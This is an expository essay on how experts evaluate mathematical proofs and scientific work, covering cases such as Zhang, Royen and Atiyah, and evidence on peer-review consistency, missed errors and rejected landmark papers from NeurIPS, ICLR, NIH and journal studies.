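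In *Prime Numbers*, John Friedlander describes that check from a referee's point of view. The editor first saw the paper on 22 April 2013. Two days later, Friedlander sent a quick opinion, "At first glance this looks serious." Other experts also thought the paper had a real chance of being correct, but each suggested that someone else referee it. Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec, who had helped produce the results from the 1980s, also refused at first, then agreed on 4 May to referee it together. The next morning a friend relayed the complaint that all the experts were passing the buck.

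The two men were then visiting the same institute, and spent long days checking every line, finishing by 8 or 9 May. (Friedlander writes "Thursday, May 8", but 8 May was a Wednesday.) Finding willing referees had taken about twice as long as checking the proof. Zhang submitted a revised version on 16 May and the journal accepted it on 21 May, according to The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available*.

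Mathematicians continued to scrutinize Zhang's paper after it was accepted. In *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Goldston called the 55-page paper "detailed and precise" but still expected a few months of probation. That autumn, James Maynard proved the result by a simpler route, so it no longer depended on Zhang's argument. Mathematicians reduced the limit on the gap to 246 in 2014. Han (2026) reports in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that researchers working with AI had lowered it to 186 by September 2026, but that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved.

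### Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality (2014)

Thomas Royen's proof was much easier to check than Zhang's but took far longer to be recognized. Royen proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which concerns quantities that follow a bell curve, such as height and weight. Suppose 95% of people fall within a range around the average height, and 95% fall within a range around the average weight. If height and weight were unrelated, 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, would fall within both. The inequality guarantees that the true share is at least that large, however the two are correlated, and the same holds for any number of quantities.

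Statisticians had worked on the problem since the 1950s. Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) reports that Royen, a 67-year-old retired statistician, found a proof on 17 July 2014. He defined a function of a number *C* that measures how strongly the quantities are correlated. At *C* = 0 the function equals the product of the separate probabilities, and at *C* = 1 it equals the probability of falling within all the ranges at once. Royen showed that the function increases with *C*, so the second value is at least as large as the first. The argument took a few pages and used classic techniques that a graduate student in statistics could follow.

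Royen didn't know how to use LaTeX, the usual version of TeX, so he typed the paper in Microsoft Word. He posted it on arXiv in August and sent it to Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years. "I knew instantly that it was solved," Richards recalled. He told colleagues and helped Royen retype the paper in LaTeX, but other experts the two men contacted seemed dismissive.

Experts had some reason to be skeptical of Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality, because two false proofs had appeared on arXiv since 2010. Bo'az Klartag, a specialist in the geometry behind the inequality, received Royen's proof in 2015 along with two others. He found a mistake in one and set the rest aside for lack of time. That mistake was weak evidence against the other two papers, and Royen's would not have taken long to read. If reading it took three hours and the proof had only a 1%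 chance of being correct, the effort would have been worthwhile as long as a correct proof was worth more than 300 hours of expert time.

Royen also didn't try to publish in a leading journal, the most obvious way to convince other experts. He had no career to advance and didn't want to go through slow peer review, so he chose the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*. Few experts knew the journal, and its website listed him as an editor. These were reasonable warning signs, but his proof was correct.

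Some readers also found the paper itself difficult. In December 2015, 16 months after the paper appeared on arXiv, Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak released a reorganised version, *Royen's Proof of the Gaussian Correlation Inequality*. They say they found the original "not too easy to follow", partly because Royen had proved a more general result and assumed that readers knew certain distributions. One statistician working 65 miles from Royen's former university still did not hear of the proof until July 2016.

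The typesetting made the paper look amateurish, but it is hard to say how much that mattered, because the earlier false proofs and the choice of journal also discouraged readers. The proof's simplicity may have counted against it too, because experts were convinced that the problem required bold new ideas.

### Atiyah's claim about the Riemann hypothesis (2018)

Michael Atiyah also announced a simple proof of a famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, but he had won the Fields Medal in 1966 and the Abel Prize in 2004, two of the highest honours in mathematics. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even integers, every solution of ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½. It has important consequences for how the primes are distributed.

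Atiyah presented his argument at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum on 24 September 2018. In *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, John D. Cook (2018) wrote that anyone else claiming a simple proof would have been dismissed as a crank. Cook had received many such proofs from strangers in the previous few days and assumed that all of them were wrong.

Atiyah's reputation won him an audience, but few experts seem to have believed him. Four days before the talk, Cook described the reaction as highly sceptical. Atiyah released a short paper and the longer one it drew on. By 26 September, Lipton (2018), in *Reading Into Atiyah's Proof*, had described "universal skepticism" in the news coverage.

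Again, readers judged the claim by its content. Atiyah's argument relied on a function *T*(*s*) with certain properties. Within the week, The Aperiodical's *Atiyah Riemann Hypothesis proof* (2018) reported that the work was not a proof and that many readers had concluded that no function could have those properties. If they were right, the rest of the argument had no basis.

Reading the paper was still a reasonable use of an expert's time. It was short, and Atiyah's record made a breakthrough more likely from him than from a stranger, though he had won his prizes for work done decades earlier. It would have been a mistake to treat that record as evidence that the proof was correct after readers had found the problem with *T*.

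*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after checking it by computer (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### How the signs scored

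The table shows whether each kind of sign counted for or against the author, and whether it pointed towards the right answer.

| Case and outcome | Content | Response to correction | Author's background | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan: most formulas true, claims about primes wrong | For, rightly: the formulas Hardy could check were good | Against, misleadingly: he was reluctant to explain his methods | Against, misleadingly: a clerk without a degree | Against, misleadingly: bare formulas and talk of "higher flights" |
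| Deolalikar: wrong | Against, rightly: the argument would also make XORSAT hard | Against, rightly: he left a central objection unanswered | For, misleadingly: an established researcher | Against, rightly: a key definition was missing |
| Zhang: correct | For, rightly: he tackled the known missing step | Little tested | Against, misleadingly: unknown to experts | For, rightly: clear and precise |
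| Royen: correct | For, rightly: Richards recognised the solution at once | Little tested | Against, misleadingly: a little-known retiree | Against, misleadingly: Microsoft Word and an obscure journal |
| Atiyah: wrong | Against, rightly: the function he needed apparently cannot exist | Played little part in the verdict | For, misleadingly: two of the highest prizes | Against, rightly: a very short paper for such a famous problem |

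Content performed best, partly because a proof's content also determines whether it is correct. But it helped only when someone with the right knowledge read the proof. Richards recognised Royen's solution immediately, while Klartag, also an expert, never read it. Presentation misled readers about Ramanujan and Royen but was informative for Zhang and Deolalikar, where it reflected how carefully each had set out the argument.

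The author's background was misleading in all five cases, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often it misleads. People remember these cases because it is surprising when an unknown author turns out to be right or a great mathematician turns out to be wrong. People rarely write articles about the many unknown authors whose proofs fail. If an editor rejected 1,000 papers for poor typesetting and only Royen's was correct, the sign would have been right 999 times, but most people would hear only about Royen's paper.

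Famous cases therefore show how a sign can fail, but not how often. They also leave out any correct proof that nobody ever recognised. Ramanujan and Royen, for example, are in the table only because someone eventually recognised their work.

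## How consistent are expert reviewers, and how many errors do they catch?

The reception of Royen's proof depended partly on which expert received it. Measuring how much a verdict depends on the reviewer requires sending the same work to separate groups of experts. NeurIPS has done this twice, with real submissions competing for a place at the conference.

### The 2014 experiment

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Its two program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked 170 at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. They divided the reviewers at random but the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the whole field, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each committee gave a paper at least three reviewers. Authors answered the two sets of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee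 recommended accepting it. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was roughly what Cortes (25%) and Lawrence (20%) had predicted. The accept precision, which is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts, caused more alarm. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both, so the accept precision was about one half.

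The committees' disagreement on 43 papers can be described as "they disagreed on a quarter of the papers" or "half the conference would have been different". The first sounds much better because it divides by all 166 papers, which counts the 101 joint rejections as agreement. Accept precision, the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, leaves those rejections out. It equals 1 − *d*/(2*a*), where *d* is the rate of disagreement and *a* is the average acceptance rate. Two committees that each accept 5% of papers could therefore agree on 95% of all submissions and still share only half of their acceptances.

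Two committees would agree on some papers by chance. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) compares the result with two committees that each accept a quarter of papers at random. Those committees would disagree on 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of papers, and their accept precision, the chance that a paper accepted by one is also accepted by the other, would be 25%. The real committees clearly did better, but the margin is uncertain because they accepted so few papers. Lawrence puts the plausible range for their accept precision at 38% to 64%. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, also knew which papers were duplicates and may have favoured those papers slightly.

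The reviewers' scores partly explain the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence model each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. They estimated the variances of these components at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. When they simulated committees of three reviewers with this much subjectivity, accept precision was slightly above 60%, which is higher than the half observed in the experiment but within its margin of error.

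### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. The new program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. This time they drew a new pair of committees for every paper, without telling the reviewers or area chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

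| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Accept precision expected by chance | 25% | 22.7% |

The results are very close, and the small drop in disagreement may not be real. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the initial reviews, and the calculation counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

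The chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the disagreement. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real dispute. In 45%, they stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. These answers covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, and those who responded may have been more confident in their work than those who didn't. Borderline papers can't explain every disagreement, though, because on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. An author who received three or four matching reviews would have had no reason to suspect that another committee might decide differently.

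The two committees agreed least on which papers to select for talks or "spotlights", which NeurIPS gives to a few accepted papers. They chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for these honours, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the committees did only 8% better than chance at that level of selectivity, compared with 35% better for ordinary acceptance. Choosing a talk also involves guessing what a broad audience will enjoy, so these figures don't purely measure how well the committees judged quality.

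Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found that when judging whether applications should be funded, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the weaker ones but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because two people are less likely to agree by chance on which applications belong to a small group than to a large one. Even so, the low agreement suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to pick out the rare exceptional submission.

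### Has reviewing become less consistent?

Duplicating reviews is a lot of work, and the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the reviewing load. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tries to estimate the same quantity without it. Huang, an independent researcher, used public data on 36,113 papers from another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), for the years 2017 to 2025. The method has three steps:

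1. Compare the scores that different reviewers gave the same paper, to estimate how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer.
2. Use past decisions to estimate which scores lead to acceptance.
3. Simulate two committees for each paper and count how often they disagree.

The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, depending on the year. Huang tested the method by adjusting the 2021 simulation to match the acceptance rate in the NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, well below the 26.6% observed in the experiment among papers with a decision. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. However, assuming much noisier reviewers gave nearly the same prediction, so the test can't establish how noisy reviewers are.

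ICLR submissions grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no robust trend in how unstable decisions were. Estimated disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. ICLR also moved from three reviewers per paper to about four in 2021, which should have reduced disagreement. With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise came from withdrawals. Low-scoring papers were increasingly withdrawn before a decision, so the remaining papers were harder to decide on. Huang had only nine yearly figures and made several choices of method after seeing the results, so the analysis could easily have missed a slow deterioration.

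### Journals and grant panels

Studies of journal peer review usually compare individual reviewers rather than whole committees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combines 48 such studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and reports two statistics.

Cohen's kappa measures how much reviewers agree on categories such as "accept" and "reject", after allowing for chance. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The 2014 NeurIPS committees agreed on 74.1% of papers and would have agreed on 62.5% by chance, so their kappa was (74.1 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5), or about 0.31. The average kappa for journal reviewers was 0.17. Each NeurIPS decision drew on at least three reviews and a discussion, so the gap doesn't show that journals choose worse reviewers.

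The intraclass correlation for numerical scores is the share of variation that comes from differences between manuscripts. The rest comes from differences between reviewers of the same manuscript. Bornmann and colleagues found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. The equivalent figure for a single NeurIPS review in 2014, calculated from the three variances above, is 1.28/2.79, or 0.46.

Even 0.34 may overstate agreement between reviewers. Small studies tended to report better agreement than large ones, probably because a small study with a disappointing result is less likely to be published. An average that gives more weight to the large studies is only 0.23. Agreement did not differ detectably between the natural and social sciences, or between journals that hid authors' names and those that did not.

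The best-known experiment on grant review recreated the process used by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess applications from the same group of 25. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

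Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but it did not make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), by the same team, reports agreement in mock panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Even a unanimous panel may therefore give scores that a different panel would not reproduce.

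The NIH result partly reflects which applications the team chose. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that NIH had eventually funded all of them, some immediately and some after revision. When every application is fairly good, quality varies little, and any measure of agreement based on that variation will be low. The experiment shows that reviewers could not separate good applications from excellent ones, but not whether they would have recognised a hopeless one.

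Agreement about ordinary applicants is better but still poor. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. The reliability of a single review, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging reviews improves reliability because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23, the figure at the largest funder, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.47. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly regard as good, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

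Expert reviewers sometimes agree closely. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications for European Union research fellowships and training grants. They warn that differences in procedure and statistics make it difficult to compare these results with those of other funders.

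### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Two reviewers can agree that a paper is good because both missed the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

Schroter and colleagues published the largest of the experiments described here in 2008, using reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several experiments of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

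Reviewers also miss problems that were not planted as a test. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

These counts may understate how useful reviewers are. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early has enough reason to recommend rejection and may not list later flaws. The counts also come from papers on medical trials, and reviewers could catch wrong steps in proofs at a higher or lower rate.

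Adding reviewers catches more errors, but fewer than one might hope. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, and they notice errors independently, all three members of a committee will miss it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because an error that is hard for one to see is probably hard for the others, so a committee would miss subtle errors more often than this.

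Missed errors also account for some of the disagreement at NeurIPS. In some disputed cases in 2021, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked. The conference eventually rejected four papers for flaws it considered fatal, although one committee had accepted them. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

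### Noise or legitimate disagreement?

Some disagreement between reviewers may be noise, meaning variation unrelated to the merits of the work, caused by things like tiredness or a generous mood. Other disagreement may be legitimate, because reviewers know different things and value different qualities. For example, a statistician and a biologist who score the same paper differently may both be right about the part they understand.

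Asking reviewers to score the same material twice can separate noise from differences in expertise, which can't explain why a reviewer's own scores change. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found that reviewers who rescored material after two weeks were only moderately consistent with their earlier scores, so some of the variation is noise.

Other differences between reviewers are stable but still hard to defend, because they don't help applicants. The NIH team found that each reviewer turned weaknesses into scores consistently, but that reviewers differed from one another. Two reviewers could list the same number of problems and give different scores. One member of the team said in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that there was "really no consistency" between people.

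Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers judge particular applications, so funders can't correct for it by adjusting the scores of harsh or lenient reviewers.

There is also good evidence of legitimate disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may be more aware of the unresolved arguments in their field, though they may also have received more complex applications. Even people who know a paper well can disagree about how good it is. Beygelzimer and colleagues report a survey in which co-authors of several NeurIPS submissions disagreed about a third of the time on which of their papers was better.

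Some researchers even treat high agreement as a warning. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that reviewers who agree too much were probably too alike. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. They argue that since every committee makes mistakes, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere.

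This argument is strongest for unusual work, but it doesn't justify the noise in reviews. Varied mistakes are better than the same number of uniform ones, but fewer mistakes would be better still. Nothing in the NeurIPS results suggests that half is the best accept precision a conference could achieve.

### Work that only one reviewer understands

Unconventional papers often reach a committee where only one person can follow the main argument. Suppose four reviewers score two such papers on the ten-point scale NeurIPS used in 2014, where 6 was just above the acceptance threshold and 5 was just below.

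| | Specialist | Other three reviewers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A: the specialist sees an important new idea | 9 | 5, 5, 4 | 5.75 |
| Paper B: the specialist finds an error in the main proof | 2 | 7, 7, 7 | 5.75 |

If differences between reviewers are mostly noise, the two papers are equally promising, and the remedy is to add reviewers until the average score stabilizes. But the formula for averaging applies only if every new reviewer knows as much as the last. Three more reviewers who can't follow Paper A will move its score closer to 5, and three more who like the writing in Paper B will move its score closer to 7. Adding these reviewers would make both decisions more consistent but less accurate.

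If the differences come from expertise, the area chair should give the specialist's opinion much more weight and try to find a second specialist. Reviewers' confidence scores are supposed to help with the weighting, but reviewers score themselves, and someone who has misunderstood a paper may not know it. A second specialist may also be hard to find, as the editor handling Zhang's paper discovered.

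The specialist is more likely to change the outcome for Paper B. The other reviewers can check an error once they know where to look, just as complexity theorists could quickly grasp the XORSAT objection to Deolalikar's proof. The promise of a new idea is harder to demonstrate to people who don't understand it. One knowledgeable reviewer can therefore get a bad paper rejected but may not be able to get a good one accepted. Paper A's main problem is its three low scores, since the disagreement itself seems to do little harm. In Huang's model of ICLR decisions, an extra point of spread in the scores hurts a paper's chances about as much as lowering the average by 0.04 of a point.

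Paper A's author can submit it elsewhere and hope for better-matched reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected. If one reviewer in five would understand Paper A, a committee of four has a 59% chance of including at least one of them, and two separate committees of four have an 83% chance between them. Variation between committees also gives weak papers another chance, which encourages their authors to keep submitting and leaves reviewers less time for Paper A.

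## How often do reviewers turn away work that later proves important?

Researchers have collected many cases of journals rejecting papers that later became famous. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched Nobel lectures, autobiographies and other first-hand accounts. He found 24 scientists who had met resistance from editors or referees over discoveries that later won them the Nobel Prize.

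Gans and Shepherd (1994) asked over 140 leading economists about their rejections for *How Are the Mighty Fallen*. More than sixty, including fifteen Nobel Prize winners, replied with essays. Most had had work rejected, often many times. Nielsen quotes Gans and Shepherd's description of the survey in a post of the same name.

### The reasons editors and referees gave

George Akerlof wrote "The Market for 'Lemons'" in 1966–67, during his first year as an assistant professor. It describes markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers of used cars suspect that sellers are getting rid of bad ones, so they offer less. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the market can collapse.

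In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2003) recalls that two journals rejected the paper as trivial. A third sent him two careful reports arguing that it was wrong. The referees pointed out that farmers sort and sell eggs of different grades without trouble, and said that if Akerlof were right, nobody could trade anything. Complexity theorists use this "proves too much" test on claimed proofs, but the referees applied it to an exaggerated version of Akerlof's claim. A fourth journal published the paper in 1970, and Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics for it.

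A referee for *Physical Review Letters* objected to a paper reporting superfluid helium-3, a form of liquid helium that flows without friction, writing that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". The authors eventually persuaded the editor to publish the paper, and three of them won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery.

Other reviewers argued from base rates. Baruch Blumberg linked a substance in the blood to the cause of viral hepatitis, but referees rejected a longer paper on it because researchers had already proposed many candidate viruses. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund a test of whether new DNA could find its matching sequence inside a mammalian cell. The reviewers refused because they thought the chance of this was vanishingly small. Four years later Capecchi had good evidence that it worked, and the same panel wrote in its next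 critique that it was glad he hadn't followed its advice.

Both groups may have been right that the odds were poor, but the decision also depended on what success would be worth.

Journals have sometimes turned away important work for reasons that had little to do with the science. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy from food. The journal already had enough letters to fill its correspondence columns for seven or eight weeks, and it offered to keep his until the backlog cleared. Krebs sent the paper to *Enzymologia* instead, which published it within two months.

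Many of the other reasons for rejection in Campanario's collection concern interest or originality rather than correctness. A referee found the first paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough". The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on a new method for nuclear magnetic resonance as not original enough. Ernst later said that even he and his co-author had not foreseen how much the method would change the field, so a referee had little chance of predicting it.

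In machine learning, Cortes and Lawrence traced papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found one with more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They don't name the paper or give the reviewers' reasons, and they added random noise to their charts so that readers couldn't identify any paper's scores.

### Why a list of mistakes gives no error rate

Like the famous cases in mathematics, these collections select papers by how they turned out. They leave out important papers that journals accepted at once and papers that journals were right to reject.

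Suppose someone finds 20 landmark papers that journals in a field initially rejected. Those papers are 80% of the field's landmarks if it produced 25 in total, but only 1% if it produced 2,000. Estimating how often a rejection was a mistake also requires knowing how many other papers were rejected. If journals rejected 100,000 others over the same period, about one rejection in 5,000 was of a landmark paper.

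Krebs's case shows why acceptances should be counted along with rejections. He had published more than fifty papers before *Nature* turned him down, and this was his first "rejection or semi-rejection". Authors who submit often are also likely to be rejected eventually. If each submission had only a 20% chance of rejection, an economist who made 30 independent submissions would have about a 1 in 800 chance of never being rejected. Gans and Shepherd's finding that most eminent economists had been rejected is therefore unsurprising, even if referees were usually right.

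A famous author can also submit a bad paper. *Physical Review Letters* rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a subject on which he later won a Nobel Prize, because a referee found mistakes in it. Macfarlane Burnet collected more data after an editor told him that his work on antibodies lacked enough experimental support. Campanario counts these rejections as justified or useful, and he warns that his sample is not systematic enough to support conclusions about laureates in general.

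Such lists can also make reviewers look better than they are, because they miss the important ideas that scientists abandoned after a rejection.

### Following 1,008 manuscripts

To estimate an error rate, researchers have to track what happens to all submissions. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, did this with 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of the rejects. These figures add up to 819 published papers, but Siler and colleagues report 808. The difference barely affects the calculations below, which use 808.

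On average, the journals chose well. The papers they accepted later received more citations than those they rejected, although publication in a prestigious journal can itself attract citations. It is fairer to compare only rejected papers, and among these, the ones editors sent to referees later received more citations than the ones editors rejected at the desk. Better referee scores were also weakly associated with more citations.

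The journals did much worse with the 14 most cited papers. They rejected all of them, 12 without sending them to referees. Siler and colleagues suggest that peer review may be poorly suited to recognising the most important ideas. But the journals would also have been fairly likely to reject all 14 if they had no preference for or against these papers.

Suppose the journals had picked their 62 papers from the 808 by lottery. The most cited paper would miss out with probability 746/808, because 746 of the 808 places are losing ones. If it missed out, the next paper would do so with probability 745/807, and so on down to the fourteenth:

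746/808 × 745/807 × … × 733/795 ≈ 0.32

A lottery that picked 62 of the 808 papers at random would miss all 14 about a third of the time, and on average would pick about one of them (14 × 62/808 ≈ 1.07).

The cut-off at 14 also makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. In *What does peer review know?*, a research review, Clancy notes that the journals accepted the fifteenth most cited paper. If 62 papers were drawn at random from a ranked list of 808, the highest-ranked would be about thirteenth on average (809/63), only two places above the journals' best pick.

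The table shows how likely the journals were to miss all 14 papers under different assumptions about their judgement. It treats the 14 decisions as independent.

| Chance that the journals accept a top-14 paper | Probability that they reject all 14 |
|---|---|
| Zero: they always reject such papers | Certain |
| Half the average chance (3.8%) | About 3 in 5 |
| The average chance (7.7%) | About 1 in 3 |
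| Twice the average chance (15%) | About 1 in 10 |
| Three times the average chance (23%) | About 1 in 40 |

The result is good evidence that the journals weren't three times as likely to accept an outstanding paper as an ordinary one. We can't tell from it whether they were biased against outstanding papers or just no better than chance at picking them. The result would be only about three times as likely if the journals always rejected such papers as if they chose by lottery, a likelihood ratio of 3. The three journals' prestige makes their record look slightly worse, because the papers they accepted had an advantage in collecting citations and still didn't reach the top 14.

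The 12 desk rejections among the top 14 are also close to what the overall rate would predict. Editors made 722 of the 946 rejections, or 76%, at the desk, and the same share of 14 is about 11.

Selective journals will turn away most papers that later prove important unless they are extremely good at spotting them. Even if the top papers had been three times as likely as the average paper to be accepted, the journals would have rejected 77% of them. According to Clancy, all the highly cited papers were published somewhere within 500 days of submission, so for these papers rejection meant a delay and a different journal. The study has no citation data for the 189 rejected papers that the team never traced to publication.

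Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, questions whether many of these decisions were mistakes. Bloom was executive editor of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, and says that its research editors look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not for future citations. A widely used laboratory method might not suit a journal for doctors. This is a reasonable defence of individual rejections, but it also means that citations can't show how well the editors did their job.

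### Rejections in ecology

In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where they had first submitted their published ecology papers. They collected usable histories for 10,580 manuscripts, about 65% of which had appeared in the first journal tried. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to receive more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

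That is low, but the comparison favours the rejecting journal, whose articles benefit from its reputation. Paine and Fox also compared rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. They found that 9.2% of the rejected papers became "high-impact", meaning they ranked in roughly the top tenth of their new journal for citations, as about 10% of papers do by definition. Rejected papers were therefore nearly as likely as others to be among the most cited in their new journal, though that journal was usually less prominent.

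Desk rejections looked more accurate than in the medical study. Editors were 23% as likely to reject a future high-impact paper at the desk as an ordinary one. After peer review, they were 41% as likely. However, the survey covers only papers that were eventually published, and only 24% of authors replied. At the five journals with independent figures, the rejection rates that authors reported were only 58–71% of the true rates.

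An earlier study by Vincent Calcagno and colleagues was more favourable to rejected papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the flow of rejected manuscripts* (2012) reports that previously rejected papers were cited more, on average, than papers accepted by the first journal they were submitted to.

Part of the disagreement may come from where authors sent their rejected papers next. A journal's impact factor measures how often other papers cite its recent articles. In Paine and Fox's data, papers that moved to a journal with a similar impact factor received 16% fewer citations than that journal's typical first-time submission. Papers that moved to a journal with a much lower impact factor received 3% more. A paper that was weak for the journal that rejected it can still be strong for a journal with a lower impact factor.

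Rejected papers took an average of 478 days to reach publication, and each rejection added about 234 days. In a fast-moving field, that delay could matter even if a good journal eventually publishes the paper.

### Do better scores predict more influential work?

Reviewers' scores show more about what they thought of a paper than the accept-or-reject decision does, and large studies find that those scores predict later influence to some extent.

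Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 NIH grants in a paper that Science in the Classroom reprints with explanations as *Does peer review choose the best science?* Each application had a percentile score showing how its review panel ranked it, and lower scores were better. Li and Agha considered only funded projects because money itself helps scientists publish. They compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar publication records, institutions and careers.

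A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 percentile points, predicted 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1% of their year. The difference in citations was about 20% before accounting for applicants' past publications and 15% after, so panels were responding to something besides a strong CV.

The relationship is still too weak to help much with an individual decision. The average grant led to 291 citations, so 15% is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation between grants was 574. A difference that is clear across 137,215 grants would be almost invisible to a panel choosing between two applications. This also helps explain how scores can predict outcomes even though the mock NIH panels in the previous section could not agree on 25 fairly good applications.

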